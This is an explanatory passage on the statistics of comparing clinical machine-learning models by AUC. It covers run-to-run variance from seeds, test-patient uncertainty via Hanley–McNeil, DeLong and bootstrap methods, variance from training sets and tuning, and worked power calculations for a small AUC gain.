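Whether a seed that scores well on one test set will score well on another also depends on the performance measure and the dataset. *On the Extreme Variance of Certified Local Robustness Across Model Seeds* (2026) repeated the two-test-set comparison for certified robustness, the share of images for which a mathematical proof guarantees that small changes cannot alter the prediction. On handwritten digits, the correlation between test sets was at least 0.966, so the seeds that scored higher really were better. On the Mars Frost dataset, the correlation was as low as 0.311.

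### Applying the argument to AUC and clinical data

Jordan's experiments measured accuracy on image and text benchmarks. The theorems do not carry over directly to AUC because they apply to any measure that averages one error per patient, whereas AUC averages over pairs of patients, and each patient belongs to many pairs.

*Equivalence testing and run-count design for stochastic machine-learning experiments* (2026) comes closest to an extension. It treats the true AUC as varying from run to run, and shows that if every run has its own independent test sample, the variance of the measured AUCs is the sum of two parts:

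variance of measured AUC = variance of true AUC between runs + average variance due to the test sample

The SD across such runs therefore overstates how much the trained models differ. Clinical papers usually score all runs on one test set, a case the paper treats separately. The SD then excludes chance error that shifts every run's AUC equally, but still includes chance error that affects each run differently.

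This matters for calculations that reuse published SDs. In *Accounting for Underspecification in Statistical Claims of Model Superiority*, Sanchez, Macias Gordaliza and Bach Cuadra (2025) collected SDs between 0.002 and 0.024 from studies that retrained medical imaging models. They took 0.01 as typical and added it to the uncertainty from the test patients. In their simulations, a claim of superiority based on a lead of about one percentage point was likely to be false, however large the test set.

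However, Sanchez and colleagues assumed that the 0.01 would stay the same on a larger test set. The underlying studies had small test sets, so part of the 0.01 is probably luck that would shrink with more patients. It also overlaps with the uncertainty from the test patients, so adding the two counts some of the luck twice. They acknowledge that their estimate may be too high for large test sets and call for larger experiments.

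The X-ray results allow a rough test. If luck alone caused the differences between runs, and the subset were simply a smaller random sample, the range of AUCs should widen by a factor of √(22,433/792), or 5.3, from the full set to the subset. The median widening was 2.8-fold. If we take that figure at face value and assume that the real differences are equal on both sets, luck would account for about a quarter of the variance on the full set and 90% on the subset.

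The 5.3-fold prediction is too high for rare findings. If the pairs are grouped by the patient who has the finding, the AUC is an average over those patients, so when there are few of them, chance variation in the AUC depends mostly on their number. The number of pneumonia cases fell from about 270 to 50, which would widen the range by √(270/50), or 2.3-fold, as observed. All 42 hernia cases were in both sets, so the range should hardly have changed, and it widened only 1.2-fold.

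The prediction is harder to make for common findings, because X-rays chosen for one finding may also show another. The subset also had far fewer normal X-rays than the full set. The mean AUC for effusion was 0.829 on the subset, compared with 0.883 on the full set, and this change in difficulty could have affected the spread.

The same reasoning gives a rough prediction of the SD of AUC between runs. The patient-level results of Zech and colleagues imply that each X-ray's rank moves by roughly 10 percentile points (one SD) from run to run. If different X-rays move independently, luck alone would produce an SD in AUC of 0.10 divided by the square root of the number of cases.

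| Finding | Approximate cases in the full test set | SD predicted from luck alone | SD estimated from the observed range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Effusion | 2,900 | 0.002 | 0.001 |
| Pneumonia | 270 | 0.006 | 0.006 |
| Hernia | 42 | 0.015 | 0.018 |

Luck could therefore explain most of the spread in these AUCs. The 10 points are probably an overestimate, because they partly reflect some runs scoring all X-rays higher or lower than other runs did, which does not affect the AUC. So some of the differences between runs may be real.

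The cancer-detection study points to larger real differences. Bosma and colleagues compared ensembles from the same training procedure using paired bootstrapping, which repeatedly resamples the test patients and counts how often one model beats the other. This method treats the two trained models as fixed and tests whether the choice of patients could explain their difference. If all the ensembles had the same true AUC, about 5% of comparisons should have given a p-value below 0.05, but 26 of 174 (15%) did.

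Bosma and colleagues conclude that paired bootstrapping is unsuitable for comparing training procedures. The excess of low p-values also suggests that some of the ensembles really were better than others. If the differences are normally distributed, a rate of 15% means that their SD was about 1.6 times what the sampling of patients alone would produce, and that about 60% of their variance came from real differences between the ensembles. The share of p-values below 0.01 (6.9%) gives the same ratio.

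This estimate comes from only 24 ensembles, each of which appears in many comparisons, so a few unusual runs could have produced much of the excess. The test patients all came from different hospitals than the training patients, whereas the X-ray study drew both groups from one dataset. The two results therefore fit Jordan's finding that real differences between runs grow when the test data differ from the training data, but two studies with different tasks and designs are not enough to confirm that pattern for AUC.

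In the worked example, luck could easily explain the whole spread of A's five AUCs, which have an SD of 0.0045. With 100 deaths in the test set, movements of 4.5 percentile points would be enough to produce that SD, and movements of 10 points would produce an SD of about 0.010.

The research group could check whether the differences between runs are real by splitting its test patients into two halves and correlating the runs' AUCs on one half with those on the other. This works for AUC as well as accuracy, but it would need more runs. With five runs, the correlation would have to exceed 0.88 to be statistically significant at the 5% level, whereas 0.28 would be enough with 50.

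## Uncertainty from the patients in the test set

If the 100 patients in the research group's test set who died happened to be sicker on admission than such patients usually are, they were easier to tell apart from the survivors, and all ten AUCs came out too high. Retraining doesn't reveal or reduce this shared error, because the test patients stay the same.

### The standard error of one AUC

The 90,000 pairs in the test set are not independent, because each patient who died appears in 900 of them. One patient who died despite a low predicted risk can therefore put hundreds of pairs in the wrong order. Treating the pairs as independent would understate the standard error of an AUC of 0.85, giving √(0.85 × 0.15 / 90,000), or 0.0012.

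Kim and colleagues derive the variance by squaring the sum over all pairs, which multiplies every pair by every other. Two pairs with no patient in common are independent and add nothing to the variance. Two pairs that share a patient tend to be right or wrong together, and these produce most of it. Collecting the terms gives:

SE = √{ [θ(1 − θ) + (n₁ − 1)(Q₁ − θ²) + (n₂ − 1)(Q₂ − θ²)] / (n₁n₂) }

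Here θ is the true AUC, and n₁ and n₂ are the numbers of patients with and without the outcome. Q₁ is the probability that two random patients with the outcome both score higher than one random patient without it. Q₂ is the probability that one random patient with the outcome scores higher than two random patients without it.

Q₁ and Q₂ depend on how the scores are distributed, which a reader of a paper rarely knows. Hanley and McNeil (1982), in *The Meaning and Use of the Area under a Receiver Operating Characteristic*, supplied a shortcut that needs only the AUC:

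Q₁ = θ / (2 − θ) and Q₂ = 2θ² / (1 + θ)

These expressions are exact if the scores in both groups follow exponential distributions. Hanley and McNeil found that other distributions hardly changed the standard error. For 109 brain scans rated by one reader, the expressions gave a standard error of 0.031, compared with 0.032 from a direct count of the ratings.

For an AUC of 0.85, with 100 deaths and 900 survivors, Q₁ is 0.7391, Q₂ is 0.7811 and θ² is 0.7225.

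| Term | Calculation | Value |
|---|---|---|
| θ(1 − θ) | 0.85 × 0.15 | 0.1 |
| (n₁ − 1)(Q₁ − θ²) | 99 × 0.0166 | 1.6 |
| (n₂ − 1)(Q₂ − θ²) | 899 × 0.0586 | 52.7 |
| Sum | | 54.4 |

Dividing 54.4 by 90,000 and taking the square root gives a standard error of about 0.025, more than five times the SD between A's runs. The 95% confidence interval is 0.80 to 0.90.

Nearly all of the sum comes from the last term. Its factor of 899 almost cancels the 900 in the denominator, leaving roughly 0.0586 divided by the number of deaths. Doubling the survivors to 1,800 would therefore reduce the standard error only from 0.0246 to 0.0244, while doubling the deaths to 200 would reduce it to 0.018.

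### DeLong's method

Kim and colleagues warn that assuming a distribution because its formulas are convenient can give inaccurate intervals. An analyst who has each patient's score doesn't need to assume a distribution. The usual alternative is a method that DeLong and colleagues published in 1988, which estimates the variance of the AUC from the observed ranking.

The first step is to work out, for each patient, the share of the other group that the model ranks correctly against that patient. The seven made-up patients from the start, with an AUC of 0.79, give these shares:

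| Patient | Pairs in the right order | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Died, 0.90 | 4 of 4 | 1.000 |
| Died, 0.60 | 3 of 4 | 0.750 |
| Died, 0.40 | 2½ of 4 | 0.625 |
| Survived, 0.70 | 1 of 3 | 0.333 |
| Survived, 0.40 | 2½ of 3 | 0.833 |
| Survived, 0.30 | 3 of 3 | 1.000 |
| Survived, 0.10 | 3 of 3 | 1.000 |

The mean share is 0.79 in each group, since both means count the same 12 pairs. The second step is to calculate the variance of the shares within each group, using the n − 1 formula, and divide it by the size of that group:

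SE = √(0.0365/3 + 0.0995/4) = √0.0370 = 0.19

An interval of 0.79 ± 1.96 × 0.19 would extend to 1.17, but an AUC cannot exceed 1. The method assumes that the AUC is roughly normally distributed over repeated test sets, and seven patients are far too few for that assumption to hold.

To compare two models, the analyst subtracts one model's share from the other's for each patient and applies the same formula to these differences, which gives the standard error of the difference in AUC. The difference in AUC divided by its standard error is a z score. The difference is significant at the 5% level if the z score is above 1.96 or below −1.96.

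Chen, Samuelson and colleagues (2013), in *On the assessment of the added value of new predictive biomarkers*, applied DeLong's test to simulated scores from two equally good models, with 100 to 300 patients. A test at the 5% level should find a difference in 5% of such comparisons, and DeLong's test did so in 4.4% to 5.4%.

### The patient bootstrap

Bootstrapping estimates the uncertainty by repeated sampling instead of a formula. The analyst draws 1,000 patients at random from the 1,000 in the test set, putting each one back before the next draw, so some patients appear several times and about 37% not at all. The analyst then calculates the AUC on this sample and repeats the procedure several thousand times. The middle 95% of these AUCs is the percentile bootstrap interval.

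Two common variants use the same draws. The basic bootstrap reflects the percentile interval around the original estimate. If the AUC is 0.85 and the percentiles are 0.80 and 0.89, the basic interval is 0.81 to 0.90. The bias-corrected and accelerated (BCa) bootstrap adjusts the two percentiles to allow for bias and skew.

André, Heitz and colleagues (2026), in *Performance uncertainty in medical image analysis*, compared the three. For classification they took the outputs of 19 trained models on each of 12 imaging tasks, fitted a smooth distribution to each set of outputs, and treated that distribution as the whole population. This gave every model a known true AUC. They then drew thousands of artificial test sets of each size and counted how often the intervals contained the true AUC.

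The basic bootstrap was usually the least reliable. The percentile method worked acceptably across almost all measures and sample sizes. For AUC, BCa did better in small samples. In the typical task, 25 cases were enough for the percentile interval to contain the true AUC at least 92.5% of the time.

A reliable interval can still be too wide to be useful. In the typical task, the interval for AUC was more than 0.05 wide even with 1,000 cases. The research group's interval, from 0.80 to 0.90, is nearly twice that width. According to the Hanley–McNeil formula, the group would need about 3,700 patients, 370 of whom died, to narrow it to 0.05.

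The figure of 25 cases does not apply to rare outcomes. In the worked example, 25 patients would include two or three deaths, and André and colleagues traced most failures of classification intervals to test sets in which one class was rare. Their study did not include DeLong's method or the Hanley–McNeil formula, so it does not show whether either is better than a bootstrap.

All of these methods assume that the observations are independent. If a test set has several images of each patient, resampling individual images will usually give an interval that is too narrow. Resampling patients, and keeping all of each patient's images together, avoids this.

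This takes little effort. André and colleagues bootstrapped the AUC at all their smaller sample sizes in a total of less than 20 seconds. *pROC* (Robin, Turck and colleagues, 2011) describes a free R package that computes confidence intervals for AUCs and tests the difference between two AUCs.

### Two models on the same patients

An error of 0.025 in each AUC does not mean an error of that size in the difference between them. If the deaths in the test set are unusually easy to recognise, A and B both benefit, and most of the benefit disappears when one AUC is subtracted from the other. Hanley and McNeil's second paper, *A method of comparing the areas under receiver operating characteristic curves* (1983), showed how to take this into account. For two models with the same standard error:

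SE of the paired difference = SE of one AUC × √[2(1 − r)]

The correlation r describes how closely the two AUCs would rise and fall together over many test sets. It is not the correlation between the two models' scores, although the 1983 paper gives a table for converting one into the other.

| r | SE of the difference | Gain needed for significance at the 5% level |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (different patients for each model) | 0.035 | 0.068 |
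| 0.5 | 0.025 | 0.048 |
| 0.8 | 0.016 | 0.030 |
| 0.9 | 0.011 | 0.022 |
| 0.95 | 0.008 | 0.015 |
| 0.99 | 0.003 | 0.007 |

If the correlation r is 0.9 for one of A's models and one of B's, the standard error of the difference is 0.011, and a gain of 0.006 is about half a standard error. The 95% confidence interval for the gain runs from −0.016 to 0.028, so the data are compatible with B being clearly better, no better, or clearly worse. The gain would be significant only if r exceeded 0.992.

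Such a high correlation is unlikely. Even the AUCs of two of A's models would probably be less correlated than that. With a standard error of 0.0246 for each AUC and an SD of 0.0045 between runs, their correlation would be about 0.97 if the spread between runs is entirely due to chance. The correlation should be lower still for models from two different procedures.

The same formula gives the test set size needed to detect a gain. A comparison has 80% power, meaning an 80% chance of a significant result at the 5% level, when the true gain is 2.80 times its standard error (1.96 for the significance threshold plus 0.84 for the power). A true gain of 0.006 therefore needs a standard error of 0.0021. The present standard error is 5.1 times too large. Because standard errors shrink with the square root of the sample size, the group needs 26 times as many patients, or about 26,000 with 2,600 deaths,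 even if run-to-run variation is ignored. If each model were tested on different patients, each would need about 260,000.

Larger gains are much easier to detect. In one of Hanley and McNeil's examples, a one-sided test would need 176 patients with the disease and 176 without for each model to detect a rise in AUC from 0.825 to 0.900 with 80% power, if each model were tested on different patients.

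With its actual 1,000 patients, the group has about 8% power to detect a true gain of 0.006. A significant result would also be misleading, because the observed difference would have to be at least 0.022, more than three times the true gain.

### Gains in published papers

Few published comparisons have test sets close to this size. In *False Promises in Medical Imaging AI*, Christodoulou, Reinke and colleagues (2025) examined 347 papers from the 2023 MICCAI conference, including 126 on classification and the 221 segmentation papers from their earlier study. The median test set had 500 images in the classification papers and 62 in the segmentation papers. The median lead over the runner-up was 0.01 for both types, but only 13% of the classification papers and 10% of the segmentation papers tested whether a gain was significant.

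For the papers that reported enough detail, Christodoulou and colleagues estimated the probability that the runner-up was in fact at least as good as the winner. They counted a probability above 5% as high.

| | Classification | Segmentation |
|---|---|---|
| Papers in this analysis | 43 | 131 |
| Performance measure | Accuracy | Dice score |
| Probability of a false claim above 5% | 86% of papers | 53% of papers |
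| Probability of a false claim above 30% | 58% of papers | 25% of papers |
| Test set needed to support a gain of 0.01 | At least 8 times the median | 10 times the median |

The classification results are for accuracy, so they do not apply directly to AUC. They also depend on an assumption about how often both methods classify the same image correctly. Which method is more accurate depends only on the images that one gets right and the other gets wrong, and papers almost never report how many there are. Christodoulou and colleagues therefore assumed that both methods were right on 67% of images, the median for five network designs on 12 other imaging tasks.

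That figure is impossible for two accurate methods. Methods that are right on 85% and 84% of images, for example, must both be right on at least 69%. In such cases, Christodoulou and colleagues used the nearest possible value, which implies that the two methods never get the same image wrong. Real methods tend to fail on the same difficult images, so this choice probably overstates the risk of a false claim.

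It does not overturn the main finding, though. On 500 images, accuracies of 85% and 84% differ by five images. If the methods never share an error, they disagree on 155 images, and the formula from Christodoulou and colleagues gives a 34% probability of a false claim. If they disagree on only 45, the probability is still 23%. It falls below 5% only if they disagree on seven or fewer. On 4,000 images, the same gain would be 40 images, and the probability would be below 5% even if the methods disagreed on almost 600. Christodoulou and colleagues also repeated the analysis with overlaps of 47% and 83%, and the probability stayed above 5% for most classification papers.

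### Nested models

DeLong's test has a known problem with nested models, where one model has all the predictors of the other plus at least one more. Researchers often compare such models to find out whether a new blood test improves an existing risk score. Vickers and colleagues (2011), in *One statistical test is sufficient for assessing new predictive markers*, found that DeLong's test gave far fewer false positives than the intended 5% in simulations with a useless new predictor. The test also missed many predictors that did help.

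A useless predictor gets a weight close to zero, so the models with and without it rank the patients almost identically. The difference in AUC then does not follow the normal distribution that the test assumes. Vickers and colleagues recommend testing the new predictor within the regression model instead, for example with a likelihood-ratio test, which measures how much better the model fits the data with the predictor than without it.

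Chen and colleagues, at the US Food and Drug Administration, attribute the problem to how Vickers and colleagues used DeLong's test in their simulations. The test is meant to compare two finished models on a separate set of patients, but Vickers and colleagues fitted new models in every round and scored them on the patients used for fitting. Chen and colleagues argue that the test also works for nested models when it is used as intended. Their own simulations only partly support this, because the two models' scores had a correlation of 0 or 0.6, whereas adding a weak predictor to a model would leave the correlation between the old and new scores close to 1.

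A likelihood-ratio test assesses whether the predictor carries any information, while DeLong's test assesses whether one fitted model ranks future patients better than another. *Limited Incremental Value of Six Haemogram-Derived Inflammatory Indices for Detecting Endometrial Carcinoma*, a study of blood-count measures, uses the likelihood-ratio test to decide whether each measure adds anything. It gives a DeLong interval only to describe the change in AUC, and labels the interval approximate.

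### Combining runs and patients

DeLong's method requires finished models, which matters for the research group as well. The method can compare one of B's trained models with one of A's, but Chen and colleagues point out that it is not appropriate when the models will be retrained and the analyst wants to include the resulting variation. For an average over five runs, the calculation needs to include uncertainty from both the test patients and the retraining.

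Radiology has long had the same problem. When several radiologists read the same scans, the average result depends on which radiologists took part and on which patients they saw. Chen and Gallas (2010) show that repeated training of a classifier has the same structure, with trained models in place of readers. The AUC of any one run is then a sum of four parts:

AUC of a run = long-run mean + run effect + patient effect + run-by-patient effect

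The run effect is the amount by which this trained model is really better or worse than the average one. The patient effect is the error that the test set causes in every run alike. The run-by-patient effect is the luck of this particular model with these particular patients, which could explain most of the spread in the chest X-ray study by Zech and colleagues. Averaging over S runs gives:

**variance of the mean AUC = (run variance)/S + patient variance + (run-by-patient variance)/S**

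Only the first and third terms shrink as S grows. The patient effect is the same in every run, so averaging does not change it.

For procedure A, the variance between runs, which covers the first and third terms, is 0.0045², or 0.000020. The Hanley–McNeil formula gives a variance of 0.000605 for a single AUC. If the spread between runs is entirely due to chance, the 0.000605 already includes the variance between runs, and subtracting it leaves a patient variance of 0.000585.

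| Training runs | Standard error from the runs alone | Full standard error of the mean AUC |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.0045 | 0.0246 |
| 5 | 0.0020 | 0.0243 |
| 30 | 0.0008 | 0.0242 |
| 1,000 | 0.0001 | 0.0242 |

Even a thousand runs would reduce the full standard error by less than 2%. In the study by Zech and colleagues, AUC ranges over 50 runs were also narrower than DeLong intervals.

Extra runs help more with the difference between A and B, because pairing has already removed much of the patient variance. Under the same assumptions, the standard error of the difference falls from 0.0110 with one run of each procedure to 0.0097 with five, and no number of runs can bring it below 0.0093. The gain of 0.006 could still easily be due to chance. A standard error calculated only from the variation between the five runs would be 0.0026, about a quarter of the right value.

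The group can obtain such a standard error from its own data by bootstrapping patients while keeping all the runs' predictions together:

1. Make a table with one row per patient, containing the outcome and the ten predicted risks, five from A's models and five from B's.
2. Draw 1,000 rows with replacement. Each drawn patient brings along all ten predictions.
3. Calculate the ten AUCs on the drawn rows, average A's five and B's five, and subtract.
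4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 several thousand times. The SD of the differences is the standard error, and their middle 95% is the confidence interval.

DeLong's method can estimate the uncertainty from the patients in the test set without resampling. The analyst averages each patient's contribution to the AUC over the five runs of a procedure, then calculates the variances.

Both calculations include the patient variance and the run-by-patient variance, but they treat the ten trained models as fixed. If some runs really are better than others, the run variance must be added too. One way to do this is to also draw the runs with replacement in step 2, but five runs give only a rough estimate, and this method counts the chance variation in individual runs twice.

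Stacking the five sets of predictions and analysing them as if they came from 5,000 patients understates the standard error. For A, the formula would give 0.011 instead of 0.024, and with 30 runs it would give 0.0045. Drawing a separate bootstrap sample for each run has much the same effect, because the patient errors then partly cancel in the average. They cannot cancel this way when every run has the same patients.

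Zeng, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Widespread use of invalid statistical tests in biomedical machine learning*, measured how often this kind of mistake produces false positives. They used cross-validation to compare pairs of equally good models, so any significant difference was a false positive. On a forest cover dataset, DeLong's test on the cross-validated predictions gave false positives 21% of the time instead of 5%. When they repeated the cross-validation 30 times and entered all the predictions, the rate rose to 77%. The 21% rate is already too high because cross-validation trains its models on overlapping data, a problem the research group's fixed split does not have. The rise to 77% comes from counting the same cases repeatedly as if they were new.

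The equation for runs and patients also treats the training set as fixed. Training on different patients would have produced different models, and in *A general model for finite-sample effects in training and testing*, Beiden, Maloof and Wagner conclude that this source of uncertainty is more often the largest in comparisons between algorithms.

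## Variation from training patients, tuning choices and hospitals

The research group changed only the seed between A's five runs. It trained all five models on the same patients with the same settings, such as the number of layers and the learning rate. If every patient also came from one hospital, the SD of 0.0045 doesn't measure how A's performance would change if the group had trained it on other patients, chosen other settings or tested it at another hospital.

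### Measuring one source at a time

In *Accounting for Variance in Machine Learning Benchmarks*, Bouthillier, Delaunay and colleagues (2021) measured several sources of variation separately on five tasks: classifying photographs, outlining objects in photographs, two language tasks, and predicting which protein fragments bind to a molecule of the immune system. For each source within training, they trained a network 200 times, varying only that source.

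Drawing training examples with replacement and testing each network on the examples left out produced the most variance. Changing only the starting weights generally produced less than half as much variance, which means an SD at most about 70% as large. Changing the order of the training data had about the same effect as changing the starting weights.

Developers usually find the settings by tuning, which means training the model with many combinations and keeping the one that does best on the validation set. Bouthillier and colleagues ran each of three search methods 20 times, with up to 200 trials per search. Different searches found different settings, and on average this caused as much variance as changing the starting weights. If a group tunes once and then runs five seeds, its SD includes none of that variance.

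None of the five tasks involves clinical risk prediction. The figure for data also combines two effects, because each new draw changes both the training and test examples. On the three classification tasks, Bouthillier and colleagues compared the observed SD with √[p(1 − p)/n], where p is the error rate and n is the number of test examples. The two were close, so most of the variance from the data probably came from the test examples.

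The same is true of a larger experiment that measured AUC. *Quantifying Inherent Randomness in Machine Learning Algorithms* reports models that predict which of a million home loans will run into trouble. The models were trained with 50 different seeds on one fixed split, then with one fixed seed on 50 different splits.

| | Highest minus lowest AUC, 50 training seeds | Highest minus lowest AUC, 50 splits |
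|---|---|---|
| Neural network | 0.0096 | 0.0187 |
| Gradient boosting | 0.0028 | 0.0177 |
| Random forest | 0.0011 | 0.0181 |

Changing the training seed affected the neural network's AUC nine times as much as the random forest's, but changing the split affected all three methods equally. Each test set had about 2,000 troubled loans. According to the Hanley–McNeil formula, random selection of test loans alone would separate the highest and lowest of 50 AUCs by about 0.022, enough to explain the whole right-hand column.

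### Averaging runs that share the same luck

When several runs have the same training patients, test patients and settings, any luck in those choices affects all of them, so their results are correlated. Bouthillier and colleagues give the variance of the mean of k such runs:

variance of the mean = V/k + [(k − 1)/k] × ρV

V is the variance of a single result, and ρ is the average correlation between two results that share the same fixed choices. Adding the k variances and k(k − 1) covariances and dividing by k² gives the formula. As k grows, the first term disappears and the second approaches ρV, so the variance of the mean never falls below ρV.

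Dividing V by this variance gives the number of fully independent repetitions that the k runs are worth:

k / [1 + (k − 1)ρ]

The effective number of independent repetitions cannot exceed 1/ρ. For procedure A, the patient variance was 0.000585 out of a total of 0.000605, so ρ is 0.97 even if we count only the chance variation from the test patients. Five runs are therefore equivalent to 1.03 independent repetitions.

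Bouthillier and colleagues also measured how much averaging repeated runs helps. They averaged up to 100 runs in three ways that needed less computation, and compared these with repetitions in which everything changes, including the data split and the search for settings.

| What changed between runs | Number of fully independent repetitions the average was worth |
|---|---|
| Starting weights only | About 2 in the most favourable task |
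| Data split only | 2 to 10, depending on the task |
| Everything except the tuned settings | 2 to 100, depending on the task |

The usual practice in the field was to change only the starting weights between runs, and this gave the least accurate mean. Changing more things between runs spreads out the individual results but makes their mean more accurate, because the runs have fewer chance effects in common. A paper with a larger figure after the plus-minus sign may therefore have the more reliable mean.

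A hundred runs that changed everything except the settings took only 21 hours, compared with 1,070 hours for a hundred runs that each included a new search for settings.

*Crossing the Validation Crisis* (2026) separates the error that every model makes on a given split from the error specific to one fit. Retraining on a fixed split averages out only the fit-specific error. In one comparison, this error made up 55% of the noise for a neural network, 1% for an ensemble of 200 randomised trees, and none for ridge regression, which gives the same model every time. By the formula above, retraining that neural network on one split, however many times, would be worth at most 2.2 independent evaluations.

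When every run uses a new split, the average AUC approaches the average over all possible splits of the dataset as runs are added. Those splits all draw on the same patients, so adding runs doesn't measure how much the AUC would vary with different patients.

### Three levels of claim

Whether variation between training sets matters depends on the kind of claim a paper makes. *Training variability in the evaluation of automated classifiers* (Chen and Gallas, 2010) distinguishes three kinds and derives the variance of the AUC for each.

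| Claim | Equivalent in radiology | Uncertainty to include |
|---|---|---|
| This trained model performs well | This radiologist reads scans well | Test patients |
| A model that the procedure produces from a new training set will perform well | A radiologist chosen at random will read scans well | Test patients, plus all the variation between training sets |
| Models from this procedure perform well on average | Radiologists read scans well on average | Test patients, plus the variation between training sets divided by the number of training sets |

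A hospital that wants to install one of B's trained models and never change it needs only the claim about that model. The research group claims that B is the better procedure on average, so the variance of its estimate includes the variance between training sets, divided by the number of training sets. The group used five seeds but only one training set, so averaging the five AUCs does not reduce this part of the variance, and the AUCs cannot be used to estimate it.

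*Assessment of multiple-biomarker classifiers* (Yousef, 2019) argues that other training sets matter even when developers call their model "frozen", because developers go on collecting patients and updating their algorithms. The AUC can then move well outside a confidence interval that reflects only the test patients. Yousef is writing about tests that combine many biological measurements, and had not yet seen one whose developers could show that more training data would no longer change it. Yousef's argument is weaker for a model that a regulator or hospital has locked.

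### Why training patients matter more in a comparison

Beiden and colleagues found that the training set is more often the main source of uncertainty in comparisons. This seems to conflict with statisticians' older view that the test set causes most of the uncertainty in a classifier's measured performance.

Yousef traces the older view to a textbook by Fukunaga, who analysed classifiers close to the best possible one for normally distributed data. Near that optimum, a small shift in the weights caused by the training sample reduces performance only in proportion to the square of the shift. The variance due to training is then inversely proportional to the square of the number of training patients, while the variance due to testing is inversely proportional to the number of test patients. With 1,000 of each, the training variance is negligible. This reasoning doesn't hold when a model is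 far from the optimum, which is often the case with many predictors and few patients.

Maloof, Beiden and Wagner (2002) reported one set of simulations in *Analysis of Competing Classifiers using Components of Variance of ROC Accuracy Measures*. Most of the variance in a single classifier's AUC came from the test sample, but most of the variance in the difference between two classifiers' AUCs came from the training sample.

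The two findings are compatible because pairing cancels much of the chance variation from the test patients but less of the variation from the training patients. Less of the training variation cancels because two procedures learn different things from the same sample.

To see the size of this effect in the worked example, suppose that each procedure's true AUC varies with an SD of 0.008 between training samples of patients. This figure is an assumption, since the group cannot measure it from its ten runs. The other variances come from the standard errors for five runs in the previous section.

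| | Mean AUC of one procedure | Difference between A and B |
|---|---|---|
| Variance from test patients and seeds | 0.000590 | 0.000094 |
| Variance from training patients | 0.000064 | 0.000128 |
| Share from training patients | 10% | 58% |
| Standard error | 0.026 | 0.015 |

Variation in the training patients adds little to the uncertainty in either model's AUC but accounts for more than half of the variance of the difference between them. Including it raises the standard error of the difference from 0.0097 to 0.015, two and a half times the AUC gain of 0.006.

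The table assumes that chance variation in the training sample affects A and B independently, but an unrepresentative sample would probably harm both to some extent. If the effects on A and B had a correlation of 0.5, the training patients' share of the variance would fall to 40%.

To measure this variance, the group could draw training patients with replacement, retrain both procedures on them, score the resulting models on the same test set, and repeat this many times. Beiden and colleagues favour this kind of bootstrap over cross-validation. Each draw includes only about 63% of the training patients, some of them more than once, so the models may be slightly worse than the group's own.

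### New splits of the same patients

Singh, Pencina and colleagues (2021), in *Impact of train/test sample regimen on performance estimate stability of machine learning*, tested how the train/test split affects performance estimates, using two sets of heart patients. They predicted which of 681 patients in the smaller set would need a procedure to restore blood flow after a heart scan, and which of 2,691 patients in the larger set would have major cardiac events. They divided each set 100 times into 70% for training and 30% for testing. They also ran tenfold cross-validation with ten repeats, again 100 times.

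| Highest minus lowest AUC | 681 patients, 70/30 split | 681 patients, repeated cross-validation | 2,691 patients, 70/30 split | 2,691 patients, repeated cross-validation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression | 0.127 | 0.006 | 0.078 | 0.003 |
| Naive Bayes | 0.163 | 0.007 | 0.087 | 0.017 |
| Linear discriminant analysis | 0.152 | 0.005 | 0.073 | 0.003 |
| Random forest | 0.101 | 0.005 | 0.087 | 0.005 |

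Logistic regression's AUC ranged from 0.726 to 0.853 on the smaller dataset with a new split for each run. Repeated runs on a fixed split would have shown an SD of zero. Singh and colleagues fixed the random forest's seed, so none of its range comes from training seeds either.

Each split changed the test patients as well as the training patients, so these ranges can't show how much the training patients matter. The Hanley–McNeil formula, adjusted for the overlap between test sets, predicts that chance in the selection of test patients would put the highest and lowest of 100 AUCs about 0.13 apart in the smaller dataset, where a test set had about 200 patients, and about 0.09 apart in the larger one. The observed ranges are close to these values, so differences in the training patients may have added little variation.

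Singh and colleagues also tested the highest AUC against the lowest and found a significant difference for every method with a single split. This test assumes that the two AUCs were not chosen for being the highest and lowest. Two independent AUCs differ significantly if they are about 2.8 standard errors apart, and the highest and lowest of 100 equally good results will usually differ by more than that.

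Repeated cross-validation gave very stable results, but these can still be far from the true AUC. For the best logistic regression result, a single round of cross-validation gave an AUC of 0.802 and an interval from 0.769 to 0.835. With ten repeats, the interval was 0.787 to 0.808, about √10 times narrower, because Singh and colleagues had combined the predictions from all ten repeats and so counted each patient ten times. Repeating cross-validation averages out the variation from how patients are divided, but it doesn't reduce the uncertainty from having only 681 patients.

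Some papers change part of the data split along with the seed. In *MLFRNet*, Valluru, Isunuri and Samanta (2026) trained a network to score HER2, a protein that guides breast cancer treatment, in images of stained tissue. They used three seeds and redivided 8,797 images into training and validation sets for each one, but kept the same 2,200 test images. They report an AUC of 0.9957 ± 0.0005. They explain that the SD reflects both the randomness of training and the changing division, and warn against treating it as the uncertainty for new patients.

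That SD reflects more sources of variation than an SD from seeds alone, but it captures only part of the variation between training sets. Each training set contained 80% of the 8,797 images, so any two shared about 80% of their images. Three separate training sets would probably have produced more varied models. The dataset also has no patient identifiers, so images from one patient may be in both the training and test sets.

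Valluru and colleagues gave every version of their network the same data split within each seed, so the comparisons between versions are paired. The full network had a mean accuracy of 96.10%, compared with 95.92% for a version without one of its components. They describe the full network's result as the highest observed mean and do not claim an established improvement.

### Choices that stay the same in every run

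Developers also make decisions that no automated search covers, such as how much of a network to retrain. In *Evaluation Choices Shape Biomedical ML Claims*, Vangala, Peddi and colleagues (2026) adapted eight networks, already trained on other images, to detect pneumonia in children's chest X-rays. They made two versions of each network, a "frozen" one in which they trained only the final layer and a "fine-tuned" one in which they adjusted all the weights, and tested both on the same 618 images.

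The choice changed the AUC by 0.044 on average and by up to 0.103. Vangala and colleagues conclude that it mattered more than the choice of network, because they put the range across the eight fine-tuned networks at 0.026. But the eight AUCs they report run from 0.893 to 0.974, a range of 0.081.

On average, two of the fine-tuned networks differ by 0.034, and two of the frozen ones by 0.062. Fine-tuning made an average difference of 0.044, which lies between these figures, so the choice of network and whether to fine-tune it mattered about equally.

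The choice could still reverse a comparison:

| | Frozen | Fine-tuned |
|---|---|---|
| DenseNet-121 | 0.946 | 0.946 |
| ViT-B/16 | 0.932 | 0.974 |

DenseNet-121 had an AUC 0.014 higher than ViT-B/16 when both models were frozen, but 0.028 lower when both were fine-tuned. A group that tried only one of these approaches would not have discovered by running more seeds that the ranking depended on this choice.

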